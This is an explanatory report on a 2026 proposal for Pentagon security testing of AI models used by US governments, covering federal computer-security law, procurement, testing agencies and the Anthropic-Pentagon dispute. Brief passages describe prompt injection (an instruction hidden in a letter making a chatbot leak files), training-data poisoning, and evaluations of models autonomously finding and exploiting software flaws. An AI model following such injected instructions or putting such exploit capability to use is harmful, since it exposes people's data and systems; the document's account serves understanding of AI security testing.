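# The 2026 plan to have the Pentagon test the security of AI models used by US governments

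## Who checked the security of government computers and AI before 2026

On 4 May 2026, the news outlet Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* that the White House was considering having the Pentagon lead security tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, was discussing the plan as part of an AI security framework that two unnamed sources called fairly far along.

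The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration rebranded the Department of War in 2025. It secures its own computers and plays a large part in securing classified ones elsewhere in the government. Other authorities oversee the rest of civilian offices' computer security. Congress deliberately set this division of responsibility in the 1980s, after the White House had changed it.

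### The division of labour in law

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, governs the security of federal computer systems. For ordinary civilian systems, the director of the White House budget office (the Office of Management and Budget) sets security policy and requires agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the harm a breach would do. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes sure agencies carry out the policy, and can issue compulsory instructions called binding operational directives, as well as emergency directives when a threat is serious. Since 2021, Homeland Security has also been able to search for threats inside civilian federal networks without asking the agency first.

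Most of that daily work falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in Homeland Security, as the fellowship organization Horizon explains in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards. Homeland Security may not issue directives that conflict with those standards, and Congress specified that the law gives it no power to direct Commerce in writing them.

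The Secretary of Defense, now called the Secretary of War, holds the budget director's policy powers over defence systems whose breach would have a "debilitating impact" on the Pentagon's mission. The Director of National Intelligence holds the same powers over intelligence agencies' systems whose breach would have such an impact on those agencies' missions. Homeland Security's directives apply to neither group of systems.

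National security systems cut across this arrangement because they are defined by what they do and hardly at all by who owns them. Under the U.S. Code, a federal system qualifies if its use involves intelligence, cryptologic work, command of military forces or weapons, if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, or if it holds information that must stay classified. A payroll or personnel system does not qualify merely because a military mission depends on it. Several civilian departments own national security systems.

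Authority over these systems belongs largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, whose director serves as "National Manager" for them. In 2022 President Biden let the NSA issue binding directives to the systems' owners. The White House's *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum* (2022) described this power as modelled on Homeland Security's power over civilian networks. In June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which keeps the NSA director as National Manager. In that role the director can examine the systems for weaknesses, after telling the owning agency's chief information officer, and runs a centre that evaluates and certifies their security. The Pentagon therefore already had some authority in civilian departments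 before anyone proposed that it test their AI, but only over this class of system.

None of this applies to state and local governments. The statute covers systems that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization runs on an agency's behalf. A state motor-vehicle department keeping its own records follows whatever rules its state sets. A president who wanted states to use only models that the Pentagon had tested would need the states to agree, or would need some other means, such as conditions on federal money.

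### The 1984 directive and the Act that answered it

On 17 September 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (1984), or NSDD-145, which gave the Pentagon a leading part in securing civilian computers. There are two accounts of its origin, and both may be true. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), drawing on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, traces it to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. In that account, Reagan watched the film and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could happen. In a memorandum listed on the privacy organization EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* page, an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration.

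Reagan made the Secretary of Defense the government's executive agent for the security of telecommunications and computer systems. The NSA director became national manager under the Secretary, with authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" in the field. An assistant secretary of defense chaired the 22-member committee that wrote operating policy. The National Bureau of Standards (today's NIST) wrote computer standards for civilian agencies, but a steering group of senior officials now had to approve its security standards.

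The directive was contentious because it covered not only classified information but also "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. But the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without the consent of that department's head, and the standards legally bound only federal agencies, although the White House hoped that private companies would adopt them.

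Pentagon officials defended the arrangement in testimony that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology collected in *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). They argued that federal agencies lacked coordination, that their data was exposed, and that the NSA had the experience to protect it. They had good evidence, at least, that the data needed protection. In 1985, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Its auditors considered the training adequate for only two.

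Donald Latham, the assistant secretary who chaired the policy committee, added that cabinet-level civilians headed the structure. When members of Congress drafted a bill to give the work to the Bureau of Standards, the NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, objected that it would create duplicate programs to build secure computers, one for civilian agencies and another for the military.

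Warren Reed (1985), the GAO's witness, called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, but listed unresolved problems. Nobody had defined "sensitive, but unclassified". Interpreted broadly, the term might cover hazardous-materials records at the Department of Transportation, flight-safety information at the Federal Aviation Administration and monetary-policy information at the Federal Reserve. The budget office, the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, already had legal duties in the same field, so an agency could receive two sets of instructions.

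Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the main law on federal computer purchasing, said the NSA had a "tendency to classify everything". Representative Dan Glickman complained that the White House might avoid the public notice and congressional oversight an ordinary regulation would face by issuing the policy as a national security directive. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services testified to having had no input. An official who had worked on the review at the Treasury replied that all the government agencies had been invited to its meetings.

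The worry about scope was well founded. Latham's office had assured Congress in September 1985 that NSDD-145 covered only information affecting national security, as Milton Socolar (1987) of the GAO recalled in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*. But on 29 October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). It extended the sensitive category to "other federal government interests", including economic, financial, agricultural and law-enforcement information. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, told the House committee that the definition covered all data that anyone would spend money on.

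Opposition then spread well beyond Washington's computer managers. The president of the company behind the Nexis news database said the policy threatened to halt the industry. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions to restrict information. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy on 16 March 1987 after negotiating with the committees handling the bill.

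The critics disputed who should have final authority, but they largely conceded that the military had more expertise. Socolar found the military's control over civilian information "worrisome" but acknowledged that the Bureau would need significantly more capacity to do the job. Kammer conceded that the NSA had technical skills that the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), which Reagan signed on 8 January 1988, made a civilian agency, the Bureau of Standards, responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems, except certain defence and intelligence ones. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them consistent with civilian needs. Agencies had six months to identify their sensitive systems and a year to write a security plan for each. They had to send copies of the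 plans to both the Bureau and the NSA for comment.

The two agencies kept arguing over the boundary, and EPIC lists a disputed 1989 agreement between them as an attempt to give the NSA power over civilian computer security. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush rescinded NSDD-145. Its replacement, the White House's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), kept the Secretary of Defense and the NSA director in their roles but confined them to national security systems and gave them no authority to set policy for other systems. The 2014 statute still divides authority this way.

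The settlement left the Pentagon plenty of room to advise civilian agencies, so a Pentagon test of AI models that those agencies could consult or ignore would be consistent with it. A test that a civilian agency's chatbot had to pass would be much closer to the 1984 arrangement. The analogy is imperfect, because much of the anger in 1987 was about who could withhold information from the public, and a test of a model need not involve that question.

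### How a model reaches an agency desk

Congress wrote none of this with language models in mind, and federal offices usually get commercial models the same way they get other cloud software. For example, if a civilian agency wants to give its benefits caseworkers a chatbot, the developer or a cloud company that resells the model runs it in a data centre, and the caseworkers use it over a network.

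The cloud service goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a GSA program that dates from 2011. According to the White House budget office's memorandum *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, outside assessors check the service against a common baseline of security controls, and agency officials use the findings to decide whether to adopt it. To save effort, a provider undergoes one assessment and many agencies reuse it. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms* notes that FedRAMP now calls a successful result a certification instead of an authorization. The change removes the common misunderstanding that FedRAMP gives agencies permission to run a service.

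That permission is the authorization to operate, in which a federal official formally accepts the security risk of running a given system. The official signs for the agency's own system, which includes the cloud service. According to FedRAMP, the official considers the information the agency will process, the configuration it has chosen, the other software it has connected and the controls it must operate itself. For the caseworkers' chatbot, the official would ask which benefit records staff will paste into it and whether it can open the case database. These details vary by agency, so two agencies can reach different decisions about the same certified service.

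The Pentagon also has its own scale of impact levels, which sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that needs more protection, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. According to Precision Federal, a vendor, level 6 services run on isolated networks, and users can choose only among models already installed and authorized there. An impact level describes the data and where it is held, so moving a model from level 4 to level 6 does not make the model harder to fool.

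States and localities have a program parallel to FedRAMP, called GovRAMP, for judging cloud products. Its authorizations can be misread in the same way as FedRAMP's. Wolters Kluwer (2026), the business-information company, warns buyers that an application is not authorized just because its hosting environment is, since the application needs its own controls and monitoring.

Nearly all of this scrutiny concerns how software is hosted. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's former acting director, told the trade publication FedScoop that its process checks only whether protections for federal data are in place, not whether the hosted software works as intended. The program's special treatment of AI has not changed that much. GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for federal workers. The published criteria include single sign-on, access based on a worker's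 role, and a guarantee that anything a model learns from an agency's data stays in that agency's environment unless the agency agrees otherwise. A provider could meet all of these criteria without anyone testing the model with hostile prompts.

A year earlier, GSA had considered using benchmark results (scores on standard tests) to decide which generative AI services FedRAMP should review first. After hearing from customers, it switched to model cards, which are documents in which developers describe their own models, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). Both were ways to set the order of reviews, and neither was a government security test.

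The authorization to operate is the one step at which somebody might examine the model itself, because the official who accepts the risk can ask for evidence about any part of the system, though they may not ask for much. Precision Federal tells prospective clients that language models add a layer that FedRAMP's rules were not meant to cover. The company is a vendor with an interest in making the work sound hard, but its observation agrees with Conrad's.

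Rules on the use of AI came closer than computer security rules to requiring agencies to examine the model itself. For AI in national security systems, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required agencies to test any "high-impact" use in a realistic setting first. An agency could not use a system unless the test showed that it would perform as intended with its risks under control. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not worked on the system's development also had to evaluate it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time. A separate budget-office memorandum governed AI elsewhere in the government. Under the framework, each agency evaluated its own system for its own purpose, rather than testing a widely used model on behalf of all agencies.

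### Two kinds of test

The term "safety testing" covers two quite different activities that require different skills, though officials and reporters often treat them as one.

A vulnerability test checks whether an AI system can be attacked, misled, tampered with or made to leak data. For the benefits chatbot, a tester might hide an instruction in an applicant's letter and see whether the chatbot follows it and discloses someone else's file. The result depends heavily on the system around the model, because a model that is harmless when it can only answer general questions may be dangerous once it can open the case database.

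A capability test examines what harm a model could help someone do, such as breaking into networks. The tester acts as a malicious user, or removes the model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. The agency's configuration hardly matters, because the danger is to third parties. A model can do well on either kind of test and badly on the other. For example, a model that is too weak at hacking to be dangerous may still be very easy to trick.

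Before the Pentagon plan, the main federal body testing commercial models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of capabilities that bear on national security, including cyberattack and biology, according to Horizon. By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Jane Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which suits capability tests but wouldn't work for most vulnerability tests, because those need to find out whether the safeguards hold in the version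 an agency will run.

CAISI's work was also not a required step in approving a service for agency use. A FedRAMP assessor could certify the service, and an agency official could sign its authorization to operate, without a CAISI result.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that went beyond voluntary agreements by requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their own safety tests. It did not require the government to run tests itself. Axios first reported that the order provided for independent government testing, then corrected its story. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term, in January 2025, which ended the requirement to share results. After that, federal testers needed a developer's consent to see a commercial model before its release.

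## The framework and the Axios report, February to May 2026

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a technology industry summit in Washington on 3 February 2026 that his office, ONCD, was writing an AI security policy framework. He called it a "hand-in-glove" effort with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*. The aim was to build security into American AI systems from the start. Cairncross contrasted this with the internet, whose builders had concentrated on commerce, communication and ease of use, and left others to add security later. He promised that security would not become a "friction point" for innovation.

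He gave no date for finishing the framework. Neither Washington Technology nor a law firm's newsletter on Mondaq, *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, reported him mentioning the Pentagon, compulsory tests, or state and local governments. The lawyers expected the framework to simplify what the administration considered a "patchwork" of cybersecurity requirements on companies, so a new Pentagon test might have surprised them.

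Another ONCD official, Alexandra Seymour, came a little closer to the subject on 19 February. CyberScoop's *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (2026) quotes her as saying that the administration's work would include "assuring our frontier models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In computer security, assurance means gathering evidence, for example through testing, that a system deserves trust. Seymour did not say who would do this, and the other measures she listed, such as standards and industry best practices, were mild.

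### What Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do

On 7 April Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, and then write exploits for them. (An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

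They put a piece of software and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

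Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Anthropic's previous models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Company engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically for this, and attributed the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

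These were Anthropic's figures about its own product, and it could describe very few of the flaws because more than 99% remained unpatched. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The main exercise was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

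Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. On 30 April, about three weeks after the announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A difference of one run in ten is too small to rank the two models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the institute's expert-level tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%.

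Anthropic gave only around 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, and the White House reportedly urged the company not to add more. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, as the security expert Bruce Schneier stressed in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), but the public version had strict guardrails. OpenAI reserved versions with fewer guardrails for vetted cyber defenders, and by early May it was helping federal agencies and state and local governments sign up for them.

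The Treasury and Commerce departments were also seeking access to Mythos Preview by mid-April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026), even though the White House had ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. When asked about this on 15 April, Cairncross said only that the administration was working closely with the companies to proceed responsibly. He also said that the president would probably sign more executive orders on cybersecurity soon.

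The results that alarmed officials came from capability tests. Testing a state benefits office's chatbot would not stop a criminal from using GPT-5.5 against that office's network. Mythos Preview gave the government a reason to test its own AI mainly because some agencies wanted to run it, or a similar model, on their own systems.

### The report of 4 May

Axios described its two sources only as "familiar with the matter" and did not say whether they worked for the government or for industry. The sources said ONCD had held two meetings in the previous week, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other with technology trade groups. Both meetings covered the broader security concerns that Mythos Preview and other advanced models raised. Axios did not report that officials presented the Pentagon plan at either meeting.

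The sources separately described the plan, which would require the Pentagon to lead the testing. The government would assess the security vulnerabilities "posed by a model" before public offices started using it. The quoted phrase could describe a vulnerability test, a capability test or both.

Both sources thought the framework was fairly far along, but Axios also heard that White House talks remained fluid, that proposals for executive action changed often, and that officials were still working through "real tensions". Economic and technology advisers worried about complicating deployments, while national security officials worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack. These accounts are compatible, because a draft can be nearly complete while the people who must approve it still disagree about whether they want it.

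A White House official replied that any policy announcement would come directly from the president and called talk of potential executive orders "speculation". In that reply, the official neither confirmed nor denied a role for the Pentagon, and did not rule out ONCD issuing its framework in some form other than an executive order.

### Whether Mythos caused the plan

The framework as a whole predates Mythos Preview, although Axios made the plan look like a reaction to that model by placing it in "a post-Mythos world". One of the two sources said that the framework was in the works before Mythos Preview came out. Cairncross's public remarks support this, since he described the framework two months before Anthropic's announcement and, according to Mondaq, had already referred to it at conferences in late 2025. Officials had reason to worry about AI-assisted hacking by then. In November 2025,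 Anthropic had disclosed that suspected Chinese hackers had used its AI tool to automate 80 to 90% of an operation against about 30 organizations.

The Pentagon's part in the framework is harder to date. Neither Cairncross nor Seymour is on record as mentioning it in February, and the source who vouched for the early start was speaking of the framework in general, so ONCD could have added Pentagon testing in April. However, Axios noted that it was unclear whether ONCD would update the framework to reflect Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which makes it less likely that ONCD had already rewritten it in response to those models.

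According to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*, Cairncross said in September that "the Mythos moment" had accelerated discussions about AI regulation that spring. Mythos Preview is also much more likely to have caused the executive order that Trump eventually signed in June than to have caused the Pentagon plan. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the order as a response to advances in AI models, Mythos Preview in particular. Most likely, ONCD had already been working on the framework for months when Mythos Preview made the subject urgent and got reporters interested.

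### What nobody reported

Axios did not name the Pentagon office that would run the tests. The NSA was an obvious candidate because its director already had authority to examine national security systems, but other offices were possible in such a large department. The choice would have affected the skills available and the secrecy of the results.

It was just as unclear what the tests would involve. The Pentagon could test each model once and share the result with thousands of offices. Testing each deployment, including the databases and software that an agency had connected to the model, would reveal much more about the real risks, but the Pentagon could hardly do that for every county in the country. Axios wrote of testing both "models" and "deployments", so it's unclear which approach was meant. It also didn't explain whether the Pentagon would test models that governments were already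 using, or retest a model after its developer updated it.

The article also did not report what would happen to a model that failed. The Pentagon might have banned it from government use, sent it back to the developer for repairs, or published a warning. The article described a duty on the Pentagon to test models but mentioned no duty on agencies to follow the results, so the plan might have been only advisory.

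Axios also did not report whether the Pentagon, the developers or the governments buying the models would pay. It gave no legal basis for including states and localities, which federal computer security law does not cover. The plan may have dealt with all of this, but Axios had only two people's description of an unfinished document.

### The separate executive order

On the same day, the New York Times reported a different proposal, an executive order to create a working group on AI. According to Reuters' *White house considers vetting AI Models before they are released, NYT reports*, the government was discussing the order as part of a plan to introduce oversight of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described ONCD's framework as "in parallel" with this order, and treated both as separate from the Commerce Department's newly announced agreements to test models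 from three developers.

The order concerned models about to be released to the public, regardless of who later used them, while the Pentagon plan concerned models that governments were about to start using. Only the order would have been relevant to a model that a company released but no government adopted. If a city bought a chatbot that had been on the market for a year, it would have been too late for a review before public release, but the Pentagon plan might still have applied.

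On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said publicly that the White House was studying an order under which new models would go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported the remark two days after the unnamed official had called such talk speculation. The remark was good evidence that an order was under discussion, but not evidence for the Pentagon plan, because Hassett was talking about the release of models to the world at large.

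### From "considering" to "tasked"

News organizations abroad picked up the Axios story on 5 May. Gökmen (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, stayed close to the original and reported that the administration was "weighing a proposal" that would mandate Pentagon evaluations. But the article conveyed less uncertainty than the Axios story, because it left out the remark that talks were fluid and attributed the framework's early start to the Axios report as a whole instead of to one source.

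In the agency's Macedonian version, *Администрацијата на Трамп бара проверка на безбедноста на новите модели*, Gökmen (2026) also wrote that the administration was only considering a proposal to authorize the Pentagon to carry out the evaluations. The headline was stronger than the text, since its verb, "бара", can mean either that the administration "seeks" checks on new models or that it "demands" them.

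The Armenian news site mitk.am went further. Citing Axios, it reported that the administration had tasked the War Ministry with reviewing the security of AI models that government agencies were adopting. In the next sentence, it said the framework was at a "fairly advanced" stage of development, which makes little sense if the administration had already given the order. The site did not mention the White House's reply. It then described agreements between the Pentagon and AI developers on using their systems in combat, which may have made the testing sound like another settled arrangement.

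Axios wrote in its opening sentence that the administration was "considering" a plan that "would require" the Pentagon to test models. Translations can easily lose "considering" and "would", which makes the plan sound like an existing requirement. Axios did not report that the White House had ordered the testing or assigned it to the Pentagon.

### Whether ONCD published the framework

ONCD does not appear to have published the framework in May or since. The framework is easy to confuse with two other White House projects. The national cyber strategy, which came out in March, covers subjects from federal networks to the cybersecurity workforce. The June executive order set up a voluntary program for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Press reports often call that program a framework too, and the White House does not plan to publish its details, according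 to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

ONCD's work may have contributed to the June order. According to Horizon, the office reportedly led much of the drafting. Horizon also noted in August that some of the office's AI staff had recently left. The framework's text has not been published, so outsiders cannot compare it with the order or check how closely it matched the plan that Axios's sources described.

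## The dispute over which agency should test, May 2026

On 5 May, the day after the Axios report, the Commerce Department announced that its own AI testing unit, CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to evaluate their models before release and continue studying them afterwards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

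By Friday 8 May the announcement was no longer on NIST's website, though the testing continued. White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Nobody gave CAISI's staff a reason, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

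The following Monday, the Washington Post reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quoted one person who called the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". ONCD had proposed an evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies and is not part of the Pentagon. The NSA is both a Pentagon agency and an intelligence agency.

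A week earlier, Axios's sources had described ONCD as drafting a leading role for the Pentagon. The two ideas could have coexisted, because the new centre would evaluate new models and the Pentagon would test models that public offices were about to adopt. But ONCD may also have changed its mind, or been floating several ideas at once. A lobbyist told Politico that week that there was "no clarity" (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*).

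### The case for the NSA

People who wanted a military or intelligence agency to do the testing mostly favoured the NSA, because of its skill at hacking. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said on 12 May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* reports that he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. So he was arguing for access, which the NSA could have without being in charge of testing.

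The NSA was already testing Mythos Preview. By August it was using versions of the model to probe the US military's network defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Few other testers could do that; the UK institute, for example, had only a simulated network.

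The agency also knows a good deal about foreign hackers that it cannot share widely. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, warned in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser that foreign states might attack American AI with prompt injections, which are hostile instructions slipped into a model's input, or by poisoning its training data. Budd (2026) considered the NSA's expertise critical to this problem. His argument supports involving the agency in vulnerability tests as well as capability tests, so it bears more directly on the Pentagon plan than most of what people said in May.

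A weaker argument for putting the NSA in charge was that it has plenty of the cleared staff and secure computers needed for a test that draws on secrets. CAISI's new agreements already provided for testing in classified environments and let evaluators from across the government take part, so the NSA could have contributed its people and secrets to a test that Commerce ran.

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought the intelligence agencies should obviously help but should not be responsible for all of the testing. Developers also worry that their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which the NSA does not specialize in. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the administration had purged the NSA's leadership the year before, which might make it harder for the agency to coordinate a new testing process.

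### The case for a civilian tester

CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and its small staff had a strong technical reputation. Developers also trusted it, which mattered because no law required them to hand over their models. Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating if testing moved to the intelligence agencies, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. It is hard to know whether they were right about the companies, because the same developers were eager to sell to the Pentagon and might have agreed to testing to win its business.

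CAISI could also publish its findings. It had released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including their security weaknesses, and Budd pointed out that American businesses could use such findings to avoid unsafe products. Publication might matter more than the tester's hacking skill to a state or local government choosing a chatbot, since its technology staff could not normally read a classified report. CAISI lost this advantage in June, when the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments.

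The Computer Security Act of 1987 rested on the principle that ordinary government computers should be under civilian control. That principle also favoured having a civilian agency test the models that welfare offices and city halls use. It has little bearing on whether the NSA should examine an unreleased model for hacking ability.

OpenAI sided with CAISI and talked to administration officials about preserving the unit's power, according to the Wall Street Journal report. In July Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, publicly backed federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. OpenAI had worked with CAISI since the Biden administration and knew what to expect. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester, since security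 officials might be quicker to call a model risky and delay its release.

CAISI was weak. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Nobody in the government or the industry had to act on its findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their mid-2026 models credit several vulnerabilities to the British institute and none to CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that the companies did not mention. If the plan had given the testing to CAISI instead of the Pentagon, a unit of this size would have had to test models for every level of government.

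### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

While officials argued over who should test AI models, the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic, one of the leading developers, in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA authorized Claude for sensitive unclassified work at impact levels 4 and 5, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

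Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

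Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

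The Pentagon answered that such decisions belong to the government. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, noted that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

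Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally made the designation under two laws, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

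Michael set out the justification in a memorandum described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Besides the refusal, he cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its guardrails, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

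On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law. In California, Judge Rita Lin paused the ban that month, remarking that the Pentagon could just stop using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command. Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first law was baseless. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin thought the only remaining claim specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon could not trust it.

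The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case on 19 May, during the dispute over testing. It ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, two to one. The second law, a 2018 procurement statute, defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that it covers a supplier who limits what a product can do, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. The majority found that the company's refusal of the contract clause, not its opinions about AI, had caused the exclusion.

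Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. Joel Thayer had criticized Lin's ruling on much the same ground that the majority later took. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the Pentagon faces real operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

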